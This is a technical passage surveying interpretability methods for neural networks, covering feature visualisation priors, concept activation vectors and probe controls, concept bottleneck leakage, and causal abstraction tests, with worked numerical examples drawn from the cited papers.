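Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether InceptionV1 processes these pictures the way it processes photographs. If a picture made for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the preceding layers as photographs of cats do. They compared activations in each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to the pictures made for the "cat" unit. Similarity rose only in the last third.

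Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in the early layers would be harmless, because those layers respond to edges and textures. They object to the low scores in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects. They recommend the test for any new visualisation method and call it necessary but not sufficient. A strong prior makes the test easier to pass. An ordinary photograph of a cat would score about 1, although it may contain many things that don't affect the "cat" unit.

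They also proved a limit on what a user can infer from the images that activate a unit most and least, even when the user knows both activation values. Without further knowledge, guessing the midpoint of those values for every new image has a worst-case error of half the unit's range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for functions that only rise as each input rises.

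Two linear units can have identical visualisations but respond very differently to the same image. If pixels *x*₁ and *x*₂ each run from 0 to 1, the units 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ and 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are the same. For the image (1, 0), however, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. A user who sees only the visualisations can't tell whether the activation for that image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

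The proof is about guarantees, so a picture may still be informative about a particular unit, as the small gains in the 2021 experiment suggest. Reliably predicting a unit's behaviour from its picture would require strong extra assumptions, for example that the unit is a linear function of a single input. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing how it classifies ordinary images. They recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

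### MACO keeps only the average frequencies

One way to address these problems is to use a prior strong enough to remove the noise but too simple to contain information about mowers or grass. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called MACO. It uses the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad swells of light and dark to fine stripes. Each pattern has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its bright bands fall). Fel and colleagues found that Olah's method, applied to a vision transformer, produced images with far more energy in the fine patterns than photographs have. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and searches only for the phases, on the grounds that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

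MACO uses no learned generator, but the average magnitudes still reflect which pixels tend to be alike. With two pixels, the wave patterns are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Under a covariance of 0.9, the sum has variance 1.9 and the difference 0.1. MACO would fix their sizes in the ratio √1.9 to √0.1 and choose only their signs. For the unit with *w* = (1, 0), the second pixel comes out 63% as bright as the first, which is less than the 90% under the full Gaussian prior but well above zero. A unit that responds only to fine stripes would get a picture with broad patches of light and dark, because the fixed magnitudes require them.

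Fel and colleagues compared MACO with two other methods that don't use a learned generator. The first number in the table measures how far a picture lies from real photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The second, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the whole set of pictures with real photographs. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
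|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1473 / 231 | 1097 / 242 | 1248 / 313 |
| Olah's method | 1815 / 250 | 1817 / 258 | 1837 / 318 |
| Search over pixels | 1866 / 247 | 1920 / 269 | 1933 / 346 |

Fel and colleagues left out learned generators because these would inevitably score better on FID, which implies that the metric rewards a strong prior. Their third metric measures how often other classifiers recognise the pictures. For the FlexiViT pictures, six other classifiers were right 64% to 96% of the time with MACO and 25% to 61% with Olah's method. But if the target network relied on an odd shortcut of its own, a faithful picture of that shortcut would do badly on all three metrics. Fel and colleagues note that revealing such features may require pictures that depart from the spectrum of natural images.

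Their experiment with people is better evidence. It used a version of the occlusion task, with 174 participants and output units from three networks. People who saw MACO pictures were correct significantly more often than people who saw Olah's. Those who saw Olah's did not do significantly better than those who saw no pictures.

MACO also uses random crops and added noise during the search, and these act as priors too. The average class score for FlexiViT was 5.12 with crops, noise and a mask that fades out unimportant areas. It rose to 11.7 without any of the three, though the pictures became less plausible. The mask accounts for almost none of the change. Since the fit was better without the crops and noise, they did more than choose among equally good pictures.

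### Diffusion models as the prior

Researchers still want more readable pictures. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say in *VITAL* that existing methods often give repetitive, unrecognisable images, so they match the generated picture to distributions taken from real images. Other researchers have returned to strong learned priors by using diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps.

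*DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, draw a picture that excites the chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that prompts can express only what language describes well, while many units respond to things that are hard to put into words. Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. It nudges the image towards higher activation at each denoising step, and aims to draw samples with probability proportional to

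*p*(*x*) exp(β*a*(*x*))

where *p* is the diffusion model's distribution of images and β sets the strength of the nudge. If *p* is Gaussian and the unit is linear, the samples centre on βΣ*w*. So the second pixel is lit here too, however carefully the method samples.

Zhou and colleagues tried EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a recent vision model. They used features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, rather than single neurons. For 100 random features, they tuned EnergyDPS, MACO and a prompt-based method to reach similar activations. Four people then rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made it. On a scale from 1 to 4, EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and the prompt-based method 1.95. Raters also described the EnergyDPS pictures in more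 similar words.

These ratings measure plausibility. The matched activations show that each picture as a whole excites its feature, but not that the concept the raters named excites it. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues also steered the pictures towards a fixed text prompt, with increasing strength. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the content of the pictures changed greatly. They present this as a warning against mixing other goals into an explanation, but it also means that a high activation doesn't confirm that the feature responds to the concept a picture shows. They acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

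The starting image can also bring in assumptions. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside diffusion models, starting the search from an image that the model produced while the researchers amplified the target feature. The paper notes that amplifying a feature shows its effects, not what causes it to activate. The final image could therefore keep details that are effects of the feature, if removing them would not improve the search's objective.

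### Removing the detail

One can test directly whether a detail matters by changing it and measuring the activation again. For the unit with *w* = (1, 0), setting the second pixel to 0 leaves the activation at 1, so the prior had added a detail that doesn't affect the unit. For the unit with *w* = (1, −2), setting the first pixel to 0 raises the activation from 1.4 to 2.2, so the prior had added a detail that lowers the activation. For the lawn mower, one could replace the grass with gravel in both the synthetic picture and real photographs.

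The same test would help with a unit that *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) describes in a network called SimCLR. The unit's ten top images share a pattern of "green plant & insect". Insects often sit on plants, so the unit might respond to either one or only to both together. Photographs of insects on bare walls and of plants without insects would separate these possibilities, but more pictures from a generator that has learned to put insects on plants might not.

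Making several different pictures of the same unit is a check that takes less work. One of Olah and colleagues' pictures seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they asked for varied pictures, some had no eyes, and the unit responded mostly to fur-like texture, including the texture of a spoon in one photograph. This check works best with a weak prior, because a strong one may put the same unnecessary detail into every picture. Olah and colleagues also caution that pushing the pictures to differ can itself introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes.

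A randomised-prior control keeps the unit fixed and changes the generator, for example to one trained on indoor scenes. In the two-pixel case, changing the covariance from 0.9 to −0.9 changes the picture from (1, 0.9) to (1, −0.9), and only the first pixel, which the unit responds to, stays the same. With real generators, some details may change because one generator can't produce what the unit responds to most strongly, so any detail that changes still needs the removal test.

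Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune report a case where a strong prior didn't hide a surprising result. They used an image generator to find pictures that would make a captioning network produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The pictures showed branches and trees, but no birds. To check, they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network had captioned correctly. When the network captioned the edited photograph, its caption still mentioned a bird.

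## Explanations built from concepts that people choose

For concept-based explanations, people choose the words in advance, rather than describing a generated picture after seeing it. They list concepts such as "striped", "wheel" and "bone spur", and the method shows how each one relates to the network's output. The explanation cannot include anything outside the list.

### Testing a layer for a concept

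*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). An analyst can use it to find out, for example, whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score.

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and random photographs for comparison. For some concepts, 30 photographs were enough.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations in one layer.
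3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Researchers call a classifier that reads something from activations a probe. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, on the striped side, is the concept activation vector *v*.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along *v*. This is the dot product of *v* and the gradient of the score.
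5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the result is positive. This is the TCAV score.

In a layer with two units, suppose the gradient for one photograph is (3, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0, so the photograph counts towards the TCAV score. It would count just as much if the dot product were 0.001, because only the sign matters.

Even a random set of photographs gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new comparison photographs each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5, the value expected if moving along *v* lowers the class score as often as it raises it. In one layer of an image classifier, this test removed a misleading result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

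The test is weaker than it looks because the concept photographs stay the same in every run, so even an arbitrary set of 30 may give similar vectors each time and pass. With 500 runs, a very small effect also becomes statistically significant. If the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the standard error is about 0.0045, so 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. A randomised-prior control would instead replace the striped photographs with many random sets and check that "striped" scores higher than nearly all of them.

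TCAV did well in a test where the correct answer was known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were correct. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which showed how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" followed these results closely. Fifty people who saw saliency maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

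But the researchers already knew that the network relied on the picture, the caption or both. In ordinary use, nobody knows whether the list of concepts includes what the network relies on. If a classifier recognised horses by a watermark, TCAV would miss this unless someone thought to collect photographs with watermarks.

TCAV can also credit a listed concept with the effect of an unlisted one. Suppose one unit in a layer responds to horse shapes and another to grass, and all the photographs for "horse" show horses on grass. Then *v* is about (0.71, 0.71). If the network's "pasture" score depends only on grass, its gradient is (0, 1), and its dot product with *v* is about 0.71 for every photograph. TCAV therefore gives "horse" the maximum score of 1, though horse shapes have no effect. Repeating the test with new comparison photographs won't help, because the probe will pick up the grass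 again.

### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect a concept without being trained on any examples of it. They used the network ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each kind, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then collected photographs without the object that this probe had wrongly labelled as containing it, and trained a second probe to recognise photographs like those. When tested on the original objects, the second probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

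Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that tend to accompany the object. The two probes are similar partly because the second was trained on the first one's false positives. A false positive for "horse" could also be a cow, so the second probe may have learned about animal shapes rather than pasture. Even so, an accuracy of 81% is poor evidence that a vector represents horses if a probe trained without any horses can reach 74%.

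They propose three kinds of measure to use alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images with random new backgrounds. The segmentation score is the share of a probe's positive evidence that lies inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the activations move along *v* when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or changes the background. The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained to match object outlines. A position-free probe gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image.

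| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary, position-free | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Outline | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Outline, position-free | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary probes' accuracy falls almost to chance. This may be partly because the pasted images don't look like normal photographs. But the outline probes lose much less accuracy on the same kind of image, which suggests that the ordinary probes relied heavily on backgrounds.

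The robustness scores are harder to interpret. In a space with 100,000 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any change in the activations, so it would score about 0.997 even though it represents no concept. The segmentation score also favours probes that learned from outlines. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly warn that a robustness test loses its diagnostic value if the probe was trained on the same alterations. Their remedy for misaligned probes is to add more prior knowledge about where objects are and how the network processes images.

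### Controls with random labels

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. For example, a probe for parts of speech might memorise that "walk" is a verb instead of reading its grammatical role from a language model's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control that gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it may have memorised most of its answers. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

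A probe can have high selectivity for a property when it detects something else that accompanies the property. For example, a probe that detects grass would have high selectivity for "horse", because grass correlates with the label "horse" but not with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property itself, which does not follow in such cases.

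Low selectivity can mislead as well. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts reached 74.48% on random word labels, only about 20 points less than on real ones. This made it the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests contradicted this result. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information a random task needs. If each word can be identified from the activations, they already contain what is needed to look up its random label.

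A control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations, copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, would restore a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the average gain was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The equivalent control for a horse probe would compare grass with horses on it to grass without them.

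### The photographs behind the words

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. One method predicted the classifier's output from the objects in each photograph. Its top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method, which names neurons after the objects that activate them, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. It called one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For the same 32 concepts, TCAV vectors from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, though probes could learn these concepts reasonably well from either collection.

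Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in content are the cause. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. If a collection has no labelled ice rinks, a method also has to explain a hockey arena with something else. They advise choosing photographs similar to the model's training photographs. Some of the difference between the TCAV vectors may be noise, which anyone repeating the comparison could estimate by comparing vectors from two halves of the same collection.

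Their second concern is that explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" makes sense only if the network can recognise toilets and showers. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts and scored them by normalised average precision, which adjusts for how common each thing is. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For a set of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts used to explain it, including "toilet" (39.9%) and "shower" (18.8%).

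This casts doubt on the idea that the network first finds the objects and then infers the room, but doesn't rule it out, because several objects that a network detects unreliably can together be good evidence of a bathroom. The comparison also favours scenes, because the classifier was trained specifically to recognise them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 crowdworkers to tick the concepts they saw in a photograph. The workers found 72% of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, 61% when they had 16, and 57% when they had 32. When they chose among explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. The researchers set an upper limit of 32 concepts, far below the hundreds that many methods use.

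The limit isn't sharp. Recognition had already dropped at 16 concepts, and the ticking task went no higher than 32. People predicted which of four classes the model would choose about as accurately with 8 concepts (64.8%) as with 32 (63.6%). With a few example pictures and no concepts, accuracy was 60.0%.

### Networks that have to name concepts first

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that have a layer with one unit for each named concept and can use only those units to make the final prediction. For knee X-rays, the network predicts ten features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from them. The concepts explain the bottleneck model's predictions, not those of an existing network. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes ways to convert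 a trained network into a bottleneck model, but the explanation then applies to the converted version.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the part that predicts the label learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the values that the first part predicts. Joint training minimises

label error + λ × concept error

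so λ controls how closely each unit has to match its name. When λ is zero, the names mean nothing. The table shows the prediction errors for X-rays and for photographs of 200 bird species, where the models used 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | X-ray error (severity from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
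| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays and, with joint training, reduced it only slightly on birds. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the X-ray concepts from the ordinary network with linear probes. The average error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models, so an ordinary network may not contain the concepts that people look for, at least not in a form that a linear probe can find.

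In practice, information beyond the named concepts gets through. If it didn't, a gap in the list would lower accuracy, which would warn people that the list was incomplete. TCAV can't provide this warning.

### Scores that contain more than their names

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts. Predicting severity from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept unit had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as good as the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The unit must therefore have contained information about arthritis that its name didn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those for the true concepts, and Margeloiu and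 colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only way to make these models work as intended.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that leakage also occurs when the concept part of the model is trained first, without the labels. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. The model should then have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

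This happens because a concept score is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far the image is from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". Suppose most 7s score 0.03 on "is a 4" and most 8s score 0.001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but a second network can separate odd from even here by checking whether the score is above 0.01. In one sense the explanation is faithful, because the "is a 4" score did determine the answer. But the score's name misleads people into thinking that resemblance to a 4 makes a digit odd.

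An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the label depended on three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, but the model had units for only two. Predicting the label from the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the jointly trained model scored 0.999. Each of its two units partly revealed the missing concept. The model also made one concept look more important than it was.

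Rounding every score to yes or no does not necessarily remove the leakage, because ten yes-or-no concepts can still distinguish up to 1,024 groups of images, whatever the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless concepts captured more of the structure of the digits than one might expect.

### Random vocabularies

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so researchers now often ask a language model to propose them. Good accuracy with the proposed concepts may suggest that they are right, and replacing them with nonsense tests this directly.

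CLIP is a model that scores how well a text matches an image. An earlier method added descriptions of each class, written by a GPT model, to the text. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth et al., 2023) added random words and strings of characters instead and matched the earlier method's accuracy, so that accuracy is no evidence that CLIP used what the descriptions say. Roth and colleagues also found that the random words complement the GPT descriptions, so the descriptions may still contribute something.

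Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that a bottleneck with enough random concepts loses no information from the original network. Suppose the original network represents an image by two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and classifies it by *z*₁. A random concept layer computes 2*z*₁ + *z*₂, which it labels "stripes", and *z*₁ − *z*₂, which it labels "loud music". Adding the two and dividing by three gives back *z*₁. The explanation would then be that stripes and loud music counted equally towards the classification, though neither name has anything to do with the calculation.

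In general, let the representation have *d* numbers and the bottleneck *k* random concepts. For any linear classifier with weights *w*, the expected squared error of the best approximation is at most

*s*(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖²

when *k* is less than *d*, and zero otherwise. Here *s* is the largest variance of the representation in any direction. With 512 numbers, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reduce it to zero.

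Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts the final layer uses for each class. In their own model, a language model proposes the concepts and an object detector looks for them in the training photographs. They drop any concept the detector never finds, which should remove ones like "loud music", an example from an earlier system. With five effective concepts, their model was 4.27% to 51.09% more accurate than existing methods across five standard datasets. Averaged over several limits on effective concepts, its lead was 0.45% to 29.78%.

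Leakage is still possible with a limit of five concepts per class. The theorem covers a fixed set of random concepts, but a final layer has more freedom because it can pick a different five for each class from a list of hundreds. A named vocabulary should clearly outperform a random one of the same size under the same limit before anyone attributes its performance to the names.

### Changing a concept

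Koh and colleagues argue for bottlenecks mainly on the grounds that people can correct them. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can change the bone spur score and get a new prediction. In a simulation that used the recorded true values, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Such a correction also tests for leakage. If the final prediction depends on extra information in a score, replacing the score with the true value removes that information and can make the prediction worse. This happened in a jointly trained X-ray model with λ set to only 0.01, whose error rose slightly when Koh and colleagues entered the correct concept values. When they replaced all ten concepts, the independently trained model had the lowest error.

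Correcting a score doesn't show what in the image produced it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes synthetic benchmarks for bottleneck models, describes a second kind of intervention, in which a user edits the input to add or remove a concept. If someone erases a bone spur from an X-ray, the "bone spur" score should fall while unrelated scores stay about the same.

Mahinpei and colleagues used a check that needs no edited images: they tried to predict each concept from the units assigned to the others. For unrelated concepts, the predictions should score 0.5, no better than guessing, but they scored above 0.6 even when the list of concepts was complete. Making the units uncorrelated didn't solve the problem, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses information theory to measure this leakage.

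*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage is not always bad. Leakage can keep a model accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete, and some users may care more about accuracy than exact concept names. Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest using leakage to diagnose problems with the concepts. If the label is easier to predict from the concept scores than from yes-or-no answers, the concepts may be irrelevant or may need refining with experts' help.

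Training a network to use human-chosen concepts can change what it relies on, even if the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck model misidentified 48.2%. The bottleneck model got 6.9% of its concepts wrong, compared with 3.1% on the original photographs, so its scores for features such as wing colour probably depended partly on the background.

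## Testing a network against an algorithm that researchers propose

A concept such as "bone spur" is a guess about one thing that a network might represent. Some researchers start with a more detailed guess, a whole algorithm that the network might follow, and look for its intermediate steps in the network's activations. In this framework, called causal abstraction, the proposed algorithm is the prior.

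The researchers change activations instead of only reading them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains why with an analogy. If someone throws block letters into a pond, it may be possible to work out the letters from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. A probe can likewise find information that a network never uses. If changing some activations changes the output just as the algorithm predicts, that seems much better evidence that the network uses them.

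### One swap by hand

In a simple equality task, a network sees four items and should answer "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A researcher might propose this algorithm:

1. Set *left* to true if items 1 and 2 are equal.
2. Set *right* to true if items 3 and 4 are equal.
3. Output "true" if *left* and *right* have the same value.

In one example, the base input is A A B C and the source input is D E F F. For the base, *left* is true and *right* is false, so the output is "false". For the source, *left* is false and *right* is true, so the output is again "false". Replacing *left* in the base with its value from the source makes both variables false, so the algorithm outputs "true". Neither input produces "true" by itself, so this is a demanding prediction.

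To test it, the researcher runs the network on both inputs, copies the activations that supposedly hold *left* from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In this task, guessing would score about 50%.

Suppose one layer has two units. The first is 1 if the left pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and the second does the same for the right pair. Later layers output "true" if their product is positive. The activations are (1, −1) for the base and (−1, 1) for the source. Copying the source's first unit into the base gives (−1, −1), whose product is 1, so the network outputs "true" as predicted.

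### Learning where the variables are

Networks often spread a variable over many units. Suppose the layer instead stores the sum and the difference of those two numbers, and later layers output "true" if the sum is larger than the difference in absolute value. The activations are now (0, 2) for the base and (0, −2) for the source. Copying either unit from the source to the base leaves the output at "false", so the test fails, although the layer still contains both variables. Adding the two units and halving the result recovers *left*, which is 1 for the base and −1 for the source. Replacing the base's value of *left* with the source's, while keeping *right* fixed, changes the activations to (−2, 0), and the network outputs "true".

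Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such combinations automatically.

1. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable may occupy.
2. An invertible function, the alignment map, turns the layer's activations into new coordinates.
3. The program swaps the coordinates for one variable between two inputs, then uses the inverse of the map to turn the result back into activations.
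4. The network finishes its run. Training adjusts the map, but not the network, until the outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

The original version allows only rotations and reflections of the activations. This assumes that each variable lies along fixed directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers' prior knowledge affects the last step, because the map is trained on answers from the algorithm they proposed.

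### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
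- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these assumptions reasonable in practice, and proved that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding error.

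The proof works because a map can identify each input from its activations. The map can assign every possible input a code number and write that number into every coordinate. If the base is input 17 and the source is input 42, their coordinates are (17, 17) and (42, 42). After the swap, the base's coordinates are (42, 17), a combination that no single input produces. Whoever designs the map can therefore choose which activations this combination turns into. If running the algorithm by hand on inputs 42 and 17 gives "true", they choose activations that make the network output "true". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Doing this for every pair of inputs gives a perfect score.

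The network contributes very little to this match. It must be able to output "true" and "false", but the map contains the rest of the algorithm as an enormous lookup table. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its usual answer, so the theorem also requires the network to solve the task.

Sutter and colleagues describe this construction as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find such a map, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others, so both questions required experiments.

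### Matches with random networks

They first used the equality task, with a network of three layers of 16 units. With linear maps (here, rotations and reflections), accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm above and for one whose only intermediate variable is *left*. Non-linear maps, built from small invertible neural networks, gave near-perfect accuracy in every layer, so the drop with linear maps doesn't show that the network has stopped using these variables by the third layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where a network represents a variable.

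The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

One algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first item, didn't match the network under any map. Its accuracy stayed around 50%, probably because the maps were too small to fit it. When the researchers trained a non-linear map on 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million, the map reached over 99% accuracy on those same examples.

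The next tests used Pythia, a family of language models, in versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second person is the giver. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after full training.

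The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps instead roughly followed the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

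A random network that can't do the task isn't running an algorithm that solves it. As with saliency maps that survive randomisation, its score must come from something other than what the network learned. Here it comes from the map between the network and the algorithm, which training has fitted to the algorithm's answers. A sufficiently flexible map can do the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network. A trained network with the same score may still be running the algorithm, but the score is no evidence that it is.

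### Rival algorithms with a known answer

Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment with planted ground truth. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each be true if a certain pair of items matches. One algorithm computes "*a* and *b*" and "*b* and *c*", then checks whether either is true. The other computes *b* and "*a* or *c*", then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same output, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them, but they have different intermediate variables to swap.

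The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly in the second layer, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 for the first network and 0.65 for the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

The researchers therefore identified the right algorithm with linear maps, but only because they tried both algorithms. Someone who had thought only of the wrong one might have taken 0.75 as a sign that it was partly right. The experiment also favoured linear maps, because the training procedure had put the variables into separate units of that layer. It can't show how well linear maps would work on a network that stored its variables in a more complicated way.

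### Variables that aren't stored linearly

The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can appear to find one that the network doesn't store. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map to allow.

How much this matters depends on how networks store information. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. This is only weak evidence that non-linear representations are rare, since researchers who mostly use linear maps will mostly find linear representations.

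The papers also classify the same evidence differently. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a non-linear representation, whereas Geiger and colleagues describe these features as linear but multidimensional. Geiger and colleagues' description is more useful for this test, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can swap the whole plane. Researchers therefore don't need a more flexible map to handle the circle.

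Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case. Linear maps may be advisable where there is reason to think the variables are linear, and elsewhere researchers may have to weigh accuracy against complexity. They are inclined to trust the linear results for Pythia because these follow the model's performance, but admit they can't justify this formally.

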